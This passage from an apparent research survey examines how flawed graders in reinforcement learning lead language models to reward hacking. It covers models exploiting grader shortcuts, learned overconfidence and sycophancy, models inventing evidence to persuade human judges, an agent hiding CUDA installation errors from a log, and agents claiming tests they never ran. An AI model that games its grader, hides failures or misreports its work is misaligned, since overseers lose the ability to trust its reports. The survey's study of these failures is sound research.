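Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they started out common or rare, because the phrase came along with correct working. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start. "Let me verify" died out and did almost no harm. "Reason step by", which was about twice as common at the start, took over completely, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions, which contain the phrase, and never gave an answer.

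The four runs don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the drop in accuracy follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. The product for "to the result" is about twice that for "reason step by" in absolute size, but accuracy fell far less. A safer summary is that both quantities affect whether a feature takes over, and the sign of the conditional advantage indicates how bad the result will be if it does.

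"Let me verify" died out even though the grader never rejected it. Correct answers without the phrase also earned full reward, and if those answers are more common, they gain probability faster. Eventually nearly every answer passes and the updates stop, so the phrase remains rare.

### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

The effect of a grader flaw depends on the policy being trained. When Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, it never wrote "python", so the flaw that had ruined the other two models had no effect. But accepting near misses, which had only caused plateaus before, caused collapses in this model unless the tolerance was as tight as 0.01%. They suggest that this model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding near misses gave it little incentive to improve.

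A lower error rate doesn't guarantee a better result either. In another test, Egashira and colleagues kept only the upper or lower half of the tolerance band around the true value, so on any fixed set of answers the grader made no more mistakes than before, and usually fewer. Training still went worse, especially for OLMo. A policy with imprecise arithmetic does best by aiming at the true value when the band is symmetric, but if the band runs from the true value to 10% above it, the policy passes more often by aiming about 5% too high.

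How often the grader accepts a flawed answer also matters. When it accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was delayed for a long time instead of collapsing, and at 50% training was close to the oracle run. The growth equation suggests why. A "python" answer that is accepted half the time gets more reward on average than an honest attempt that succeeds 20% of the time, but less once honest accuracy exceeds 50%.

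### Wrongly rejected features

Systematic false negatives usually only delay learning because they never reward a wrong answer. Correct answers without the rejected feature still receive full reward, so the policy drops the feature and continues to improve. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a grader that rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language, and both models became more accurate.

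This escape works only if the policy can drop the feature and still answer correctly. If a grader rejects every answer in one subject, the policy learns nothing from training on that subject. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a worse case, in which the policy could avoid the rejected feature only by abstaining. They trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for abstaining. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, but a strict model judge rejected eleven of those answers. After 120 training steps, the model said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked that phrase, it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had declined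 to name.

They confirmed the cause with a more lenient grader. Changing only its verdicts on those twelve answers from accept to reject raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss.

Yue and Vance also show which grader errors affect answers to new questions. One artificial grader accepted wrong answers according to a hash, a fixed scrambling of the question and answer that no model could predict. The policy learned which wrong answers were accepted on its training questions, and the grader came to accept 83–85% of its wrong answers there. On new questions the grader accepted only 35–36% of them, which is chance. A grader that rewarded long answers, however, made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. A policy can learn to exploit an error on new questions only if the error depends on something the policy can recognize,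 either in the question or in the form of its own answer.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which incomplete unit tests had rewarded programs that stricter tests reject, and found that about 48% of the programs were truly wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that such cases did not become more common over 800 steps, so the policy did not learn to seek these rewards. This may be because the gaps in a test suite probably differ from one task to the next, which leaves no common feature to learn.

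### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on true reward. The analysis starts from how fast training changes an answer's logit. If answers share no features, that rate is the answer's current probability times its advantage. An error does little harm unless it makes this product large for a bad answer.

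| Type | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The misgraded answer earns less than the policy's starting average, and is not the best answer | It generally gains no probability |
| Benign | The starting policy almost never gives the misgraded answer | It barely affects training |
| Beneficial | The grader underrates a mediocre answer that is more common than the best one | The policy can reach the best answer sooner |
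| Harmful | The grader scores a bad answer above the best one | The policy can settle on the bad answer |
| Harmful | The grader gives a middling score to a bad answer that is more common than the best one | The policy can stall on the bad answer |

Surprisingly, a grader error can help training. Suppose the best answer earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy produces them 1%, 30% and 69% of the time. The average reward is −0.44. Training pushes each answer up in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. That push is 0.3 × 1.24, or 0.37, for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014, for the best one. The mediocre answer therefore gains about 26 times faster and crowds out the best one. As the mediocre answer becomes more likely, the average reward approaches 0.8, which leaves the best answer with a small advantage and an even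 smaller probability. Shang and colleagues prove that this trap can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out rare enough. A grader that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 removes the trap.

Partial credit had a similar effect. Qwen3-1.7B had to satisfy two writing constraints at once, and one grader gave half a point for each. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one, whereas it could learn both when the grader rewarded only full success. In other cases, partial credit worked where all-or-nothing rewards failed.

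A plausible bluff on a hard question could fit the last row of the table. It is much easier to produce than the correct answer and may earn a middling score. The bluff could slow training even without scoring higher than the correct answer.

The theory covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. Its guarantee for rare answers also weakens quickly, because the starting probability it requires shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The classification has helped only a little in practice so far. When Shang and colleagues used it to predict which of 13 reward models would train a language model best, it usually beat the standard accuracy measure, but its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4.

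### When accepted wrong answers gain on correct ones

Gupta and Joshi name the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under group-based methods such as GRPO as the field's largest gap. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, fill part of it. They divide answers into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the grader accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the direction in parameter space that raises the group's log-probability fastest, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then q grows exactly when

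(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term, called leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over correct ones. It can also be negative, in which case it works against the accepted wrong answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so wrong answers that already pass frequently tend to become more common.

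In their simulations, accuracy rose along with reward when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5. They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to rewrite strings of digits under a grader that checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint always passed. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of them were correct.

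The condition holds for plain gradient ascent with a fixed grader that accepts every correct answer. It does not cover group normalization, so the gap that Gupta and Joshi describe is still partly open. It also gives only the current direction of change, which can reverse as training updates the policy.

### Testing a grader before training

Egashira and colleagues conclude that developers can't use average error rates to determine whether a grader is safe to train on. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, had more success with a different measurement. Their models explained why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request, and a program could work out exactly which features of the request mattered. One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. The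 policy learned to add unnecessary features, in one case citing eight when three were enough. Its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the flawed grader gave it 0.940. Training with the exact grader raised the true score to 0.871.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it scored too high or too low on average. Graders that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage for a given amount of misranking that reached the updates. Graders that gave wrong scores but mostly kept the ranking did little or no harm. A second implementation reproduced the direction of these effects but not the size of the damage. The experiments cover one family of tasks and models of about 4 billion parameters.

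Similar failures occur with graders that nobody deliberately broke. Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one study, a model judge accepted stock opening phrases, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 maths runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The survey also finds that rules that match final answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is the more dangerous error if the policy can trigger it.

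This evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Few of the models exceeded 32 billion parameters, and several central results each come from one random seed. The choice of model could matter a great deal, since in one of the studies Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting its grader even after training on examples of cheating, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

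### From shortcuts to deception

All of these experiments concern shortcuts, even where the policy wrote something false. The "python" policy invented program output that a reader could take for real, but the grader rewarded only the word. An answer that contained "python" and admitted that no code had run would have scored just as well. The model that said "I don't know" about capitals it knew also wrote something false, but it received a fixed half point whether or not anyone believed it. Neither answer was therefore deceptive in the sense defined earlier.

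Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on a model judge's scores plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were specific words, a format, a blessing or praise of the answer itself. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. It did so sooner when the feature was more closely associated with real success, which fits the findings on conditional advantage. The bonus for self-praise did the most damage. The model trained with it scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. However, the second judge only detected praise, so deserved and undeserved praise earned the same bonus.

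Such an experiment bears on deception only if the rewarded feature misleads the grader. The features most likely to mislead a grader are those that usually accompany good answers, such as a confident tone, citations or complete-looking working. These features would tend to have a positive conditional advantage, so a plateau may be more likely than the "python" collapse. In a plateau, accuracy and the misleading feature rise together until the feature alone is enough to pass.

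## Graders that favour confidence, persuasion and agreement

A confident tone usually accompanies right answers, so a grader that relies on tone to save time can still judge most answers correctly. But a policy can change its tone far more easily than it can learn the right answer, and once training rewards a confident tone, that tone stops being good evidence that an answer is right. This can happen even when the grader has everything needed to check the answer, such as a reference solution or the source text.

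### How large a bonus reverses the order

Suppose a grader gives hedged answers an average reward of 0.6 when they are right and 0.3 when they are wrong, and adds 0.4 for a confident tone.

| | Hedged | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The confident wrong answer now earns more than the hedged right one. This happens whenever the bonus for confidence exceeds J for answers written in the same tone, which is the gap in reward between right and wrong answers and is 0.3 here. A bonus of 0.4 would not reverse the order if the gap were 0.7, but a bonus of 0.11 would be enough if the gap were 0.1.

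Even a smaller bonus strips the hedges from wrong answers, because they earn more without them.

The effect on accuracy depends on the starting policy. If it hedges right and wrong answers at the same rate, the bonus leaves final accuracy unchanged under the end-point formula, because tone and correctness contribute separate factors. Accuracy falls on questions where the policy's confident answers are mostly wrong, as might happen with a popular misconception. Suppose 45% of answers are hedged and right, 45% hedged and wrong, 1% confident and right, and 9% confident and wrong, with β = 0.1. Without a bonus, training makes 94% of answers right and cuts confident wrong answers to 0.9%. With the bonus of 0.4, only 79% end up right, and confident wrong answers rise to 19%.

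These answers are deceptive in the sense defined earlier if the grader treats a confident tone as a sign of truth, since an honest "I'm not sure" would lower the score. If a reward model simply adds points for the word "definitely", using the word is closer to an empty trick than to deception. The scores alone don't show which is happening.

A grader that ignores tone gives no bonus for sounding confident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that a reward based on correctness alone favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. Such a reward also gives the policy no reason to start hedging.

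### Penalties for hedging

A grader could also produce the table above by penalising hedges instead of rewarding confidence. It could give confident answers 1.0 or 0.7 for their content and subtract 0.4 for a hedge. The rewards would be the same, so the training would be too.

Marking hedged correct answers as wrong is a false negative, but it is less safe than that label suggests. The policy can avoid the error by dropping the hedge, but this does more harm than dropping Egashira and colleagues' equation marker. Readers use hedges to judge how far to trust an answer, and a policy trained to stop hedging also stops when it is wrong.

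Even a grader who responds sensibly to hedges creates some of this incentive. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI over a series of turns, and in one condition the researchers added hedges only to the turns where the AI was wrong. People accepted 34% of wrong turns with hedges and 59% of wrong turns without them. Acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. The hedges helped people reject errors, but if acceptance had set the reward, an AI that dropped its hedges would have raised its acceptance rate on wrong turns by 25 percentage points.

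The result was weaker when the hedges came from the AI's own uncertainty estimate, which flagged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the flagged wrong turns fell by about 16 points, which was not statistically significant.

### How graders treat hedged answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models by appending a confidence score to two copies of the same answer. One copy got a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

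Newer reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led a standard leaderboard. They argue that a capable grader should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. They hedged answers by beginning them with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

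Language models acting as judges can show the bias even when they are given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five models a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade, and varied only the wording of the answer being graded. The table shows how often each judge accepted answers written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain |
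|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% |

Only Llama-3-8B scores hedged right answers below plain wrong ones. It takes 47 points off a right answer for hedging, while plain wrong answers score only 42 points below plain right ones. GPT-4o also penalizes hedging heavily, but its gap between plain right and plain wrong answers is large enough that hedged right answers still score above plain wrong ones. The table gives only a rough idea of what each judge would reward in training, because its right and wrong answers come from different questions, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt.

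Adding an emphatic phrase such as "very confidently" mostly left the judges' acceptance of right answers unchanged or lowered it slightly. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes an earlier study in which reward models also scored plain statements highest, and gave hedged ones negative scores. A policy trained on such graders would probably learn to state claims without hedging or emphasis.

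Hedges barely affected Llama-3-70B's grading when it had a reference answer, but they had a much larger effect when it compared two models' answers to an instruction. It chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when GPT-4o's answers contained hedges.

Evidence on people also suggests that the bias depends on how easily they can check an answer. Human judges with a reference answer were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones, though there were only three judges and 100 answers for each wording. Without a reference answer, people rely on tone. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how much people relied on answers that expressed different degrees of certainty. In all five languages studied, people relied on strongly worded answers often enough to run a high risk of accepting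 wrong ones.

### Whether the policy picks up the bias

Leng and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward usually comes from a model of human preferences. The models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before RLHF and clustered near the top afterwards.

Leng and colleagues also retrained a reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. Policies trained on it had better-calibrated confidence than policies trained on the same prompts with the original reward model. For Llama3-8B on grade-school maths, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 6.44 points smaller than after standard training, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Unlike a before-and-after comparison, this experiment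 shows that the reward model's bias caused at least part of the overconfidence.

But a biased reward model doesn't always produce an overconfident policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on one of the five reward models that had failed the hedging test. After 600 steps, the policy's stated confidence and accuracy were still at their starting levels. The policy became overconfident only when the researchers added a penalty for long answers. With the penalty, it also became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy held steady.

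Lamparth and colleagues' explanation for this is that the features a reward model overrates tend to be correlated, so blocking one pushes the policy towards another. A test on matched pairs of answers measures what the policy would gain by changing only its tone. In training, the policy can change many things at once, and changing tone may not be the easiest way to earn more reward.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

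An overconfident tone is a fairly crude way to mislead a grader. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary training would also teach a model to argue better for wrong answers. They trained models with PPO on two tasks, then had people judge the outputs.

In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The passages came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and averaged about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B separately with two reward models. One had learned from human verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The human judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students.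 They saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote solutions to problems from APPS, a benchmark with about 34 unit tests per problem. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run their own tests on it.

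For 250 problems in each task, the judges saw outputs from before and after training, without knowing which model had written them. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only problems that both models got wrong.

| Training reward | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
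| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The judges were trying at least as hard as before, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. In each set-up, between 71% and 90% of the judges made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the result did not come from a few gullible judges.

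The models invented evidence both before and after training, but what they invented after training was more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The trained models also contradicted themselves less often in their arguments. Their programs were harder to read, which led judges to rely more on their own tests. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program written for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the judge's first test.

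As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with an oracle that rewarded only correct choices or programs that passed every test. They had people judge 160 of the problems. Correctness improved this time, and the false-positive rate rose far less than with the flawed rewards. On the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and judges often said they were unsure. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than PPO alone, taught the models to persuade.

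### The dispute over the reading task

Other researchers later inspected the code and found that the reading task had been harder to do honestly than it appeared. Both reward models scored the argument without access to the passage, so they could not check whether the chosen answer was right. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. A policy trained under these conditions can't learn to be right, so the main thing it can improve is how convincing it sounds.

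The critics reran the training with the general reward model. With the original set-up, reward again rose while accuracy slipped. Their trained models also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The critics then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward.

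In a further run, the critics kept the new model and prompts but removed the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so missing information alone was not enough to produce the original pattern. The critics did not test whether the newer model or the new prompts made the difference.

They acknowledge that they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. In the programming set-up, they found that the training had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and that its limit on program length might have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

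Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. People with little time can't check a long article either, and many training frameworks shorten their inputs. They also pointed out that nothing in the training explicitly rewarded deceiving people.

The critique seriously weakens the reading results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. A developer who gives the grader the passage may well get a more accurate model, as the critics did, so the 24-point increases in false positives shouldn't be used as estimates for other training runs. The human results still stand. A policy learned to persuade a reward model that could not check its claims, and its arguments also worked on people who had the passage. Those people could check the claims only to a limited extent, because they had three minutes and the 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read.

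The invented statistics and quotations are also much closer to deception than the shortcuts in the arithmetic experiments, because they are false claims that raise a score by being believed. The programming experiment has a sounder set-up, but its result is less clearly about deception. The policy was trained against two unit tests, which cannot be deceived, so it learned a shortcut, and its programs misled someone only when people judged them.

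### From raters' choices to a biased reward model

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The usual way to turn the choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(answer 1 wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The difference between two scores is thus the log-odds that one answer beats the other. Shapira and colleagues use this to trace sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, back to the raters. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they sort the answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. They then average the log-odds over all pairs with one answer of each kind:

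B = average of log[P(agreeing answer wins)/P(correcting answer wins)]

They prove in Theorem 4 that if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers get a higher mean reward than correcting ones exactly when B is positive. The proof shows that the gap in mean reward equals B.

A mild preference among raters can have a large effect on the policy. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of every such pair, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Putting this into the end-point formula for training with a KL penalty gives

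final odds of agreement = starting odds × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the raters' preference multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 58, so a policy that initially agrees 10% of the time ends up agreeing 87% of the time.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when B is negative. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.02 because the log-odds give heavy losses a large weight. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however high the overall share of wins is. The negative average gives little protection under strong optimization, though, because the policy can drop the absurd answers and keep the agreeing ones that raters liked.

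Real choices needn't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Raters may prefer a first answer to a second and the second to a third by margins that no set of scores can reproduce. Theorem 5 covers this case. Let ε be the reward model's average error in predicting the raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers, and suppose all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε/(δ(1 − δ))

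With the 60% preference and δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a reward for agreement only if ε is below about 3.6 percentage points. With a larger error, the bias remains, but the sign of B no longer determines whether the reward favours agreement. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which B is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07. Both theorems also assume unlimited comparison data and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to any answer.

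Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes explain much of this preference, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also picks the better response, as on Chatbot Arena. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

### How often the reward favours agreement

To measure the bias in existing reward models, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's doubtful suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer, such as "Are you sure?". They generated 128 answers to each prompt, telling the model to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

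Agreeing answers got a higher mean reward than corrections on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Because these prompts were a minority, a test that averaged over all prompts could miss the problem. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer, and about the same for all three reward models despite their difference in size.

These figures may overstate the preference for agreement itself. The instruction to support the user probably also made answers warmer and more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. If these reward models score hedged answers lower, as the ones Fein and colleagues tested do, some of the measured bias towards agreement could be a bias towards confidence. Some prompts were also poor tests. In one, the user suggests that the model's favourite colour is blue, which leaves nothing to correct.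 All three reward models are small and fairly old.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the measured gap predicts how behaviour changes. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection, which samples N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

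This check is useful because the answers came from a different model that had no instructions to agree or correct. But the same reward model both measured the gap and selected the answers, and no training took place. The experiment therefore shows that a gap measured on staged answers carries over to ordinary ones, but not how far a policy would drift under repeated updates. Shapira and colleagues also found more sycophancy in a model after PPO training than before, which fits the theory but can't show that this bias was the cause.

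Whether rewarded agreement counts as deception depends on who is grading. If users grade answers to their own questions, an answer that confirms a user's false belief scores well because of that belief, and a truthful answer would score lower, so the agreeing answer fits the definition. A rater who knows the user is wrong but prefers the kinder reply has no false belief about the answer, so the policy has not deceived its grader. Training would still make the policy more sycophantic, and it might mislead its users just as badly.

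Shapira and colleagues think their results support replacing human raters with written rules or model judges, which might not inherit the raters' biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives a reason for caution. The study used Gemma, an open model from Google, to compare answers under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. It then fitted a reward to those choices as a weighted combination of named behaviours, and the weight on sycophancy was positive.

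## Claims the grader cannot check

Even a grader that isn't swayed by confidence or flattery will reward a false claim if the evidence it sees looks the same whether the claim is true or false. For example, ChatGPT's users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it read, so even careful readers can't tell whether an answer left out a page that contradicts it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this example in a mathematical study of what RLHF rewards when people see only part of what happened.

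### From what happened to what the grader rewards

Their model runs in five steps:

1. The policy acts and produces a full sequence of events s, such as every command it ran on a computer and every result. The sequence has a true value G(s).
2. The grader, here a person, sees only part of the sequence, O(s), such as a log file.
3. From the log, the grader forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have happened.
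4. The grader averages the value of those sequences, weighted by the belief. The result is the apparent value of what the policy did:

The grader assigns a sequence s the apparent value G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over the possible sequences s′. Given two logs, the grader chooses between them by the Bradley–Terry rule, using these apparent values instead of the true ones. The developer fits a reward model to these choices as if the grader had seen everything.

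With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns the apparent value up to a constant, and training then maximizes that value. Two sequences that produce the same log get the same reward, however much they differ otherwise.

The grader assumed here has no bias towards any style and chooses according to the evidence, apart from some random variation. Real graders are worse, and Lang and colleagues call the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Even this grader can have wrong beliefs about a particular policy. If it knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly about it, the policy's average apparent value would equal its true value, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

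### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The grader can err in either direction on a given sequence:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging each error over everything a policy does gives two numbers per policy. Lang and colleagues use them to compare the policy that RLHF favours with a truly optimal one, and define two kinds of failure:

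- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the optimal policy, and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the optimal policy, and a lower true value.

Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two, because the grader ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour each week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

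Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Under that assumption, if a policy maximizes apparent value but not true value, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that maximizes true value but not apparent value.

A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. This difference is larger for the first policy because it has more apparent value and less true value than the second. The first policy must therefore have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. Higher overestimation error together with higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation error together with lower true value is overjustification.

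If some policy is best on both counts, training can find it and the theorem doesn't apply. An overestimate by itself isn't a sign of failure, since Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the optimal policy looks better than it is. They also construct cases in which a suboptimal policy looks worse than it is.

### A hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics chips. The CUDA installation may fail. The agent can skip it, attempt it normally, or attempt it with an added command that discards error messages. The grader reads only the log. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the grader assigns probability p_hide to the installation having failed and the agent having hidden the error, and the remaining probability to the agent never having tried.

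Suppose skipping is worth 0, a success 6, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, which is worse than a visible one because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The gap of 6 between skipping and a hidden failure follows from the errors that Lang and colleagues report, and the other values are illustrative. If half of all attempts succeed and p_hide is 0.5, a log that doesn't mention CUDA has an apparent value of 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3.

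| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the installation, shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attempts the installation, hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 |

RLHF favours hiding errors. The grader overrates each hidden failure by 3 points, and half of the attempts fail, so the average overestimation error is 1.5, which matches the figure Lang and colleagues report for these settings. The hidden failures are also deceptive in the sense defined earlier, because they score better than visible ones only while the grader believes the attempt may have succeeded.

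Making the grader more suspicious removes the incentive to hide errors once p_hide exceeds 5/6, because the grader then rates a silent log below a visible failure. But suspicion can also cause overjustification. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the best choice is to skip the installation, because attempting it openly is worth 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.9. But when p_hide is 0.9, the grader values a silent log at −5.4. An agent that honestly skipped the job looks as if it covered up a failure, so RLHF favours the open attempt, which will probably fail. The policy that Lang and colleagues trained at these settings also attempted the installation openly.

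In the second example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python package, and the default log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves the log empty. When the grader was 90% sure that an empty log meant success, the trained policy skipped the installation, and the grader overrated the result by 4.5 points. When the grader was only 10% sure, the policy installed the package but filled the log with details the user didn't want.

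In these experiments, Lang and colleagues fitted a reward model to a simulated grader's choice probabilities and computed the best policy for that reward model. They did not use a language model. The policy's behaviour changed at exactly the settings the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and in all but four cases in the NumPy example.

A developer who knows the grader's beliefs can sometimes correct for what the grader didn't see. Lang and colleagues prove that the grader's choices then determine the true values up to a constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity, which consists of differences in value that no choice could reveal. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, and a corrected algorithm found the best policy at both settings. In the CUDA example with p_hide at 0.5, the corrected algorithm still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent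 would have hidden an error, so the choices fit any reward function that gives the right average for the two cases, including one that values success with errors hidden far too highly. The correction worked at the other CUDA setting, but Lang and colleagues attribute that to luck.

### Why a claim without evidence is a safe bet

The same reasoning applies to any claim an agent makes about its own work that the grader cannot check. Suppose a grader gives 0.5 for a bug fix and another 0.4 if the agent tested the fix on a second operating system. The agent's word is the only evidence of the test, and 70% of such claims were true in the past. A careful grader would add 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for the claim. The agent therefore scores 0.78 if it says it ran the test, whether or not it did, and 0.5 if it admits it didn't.

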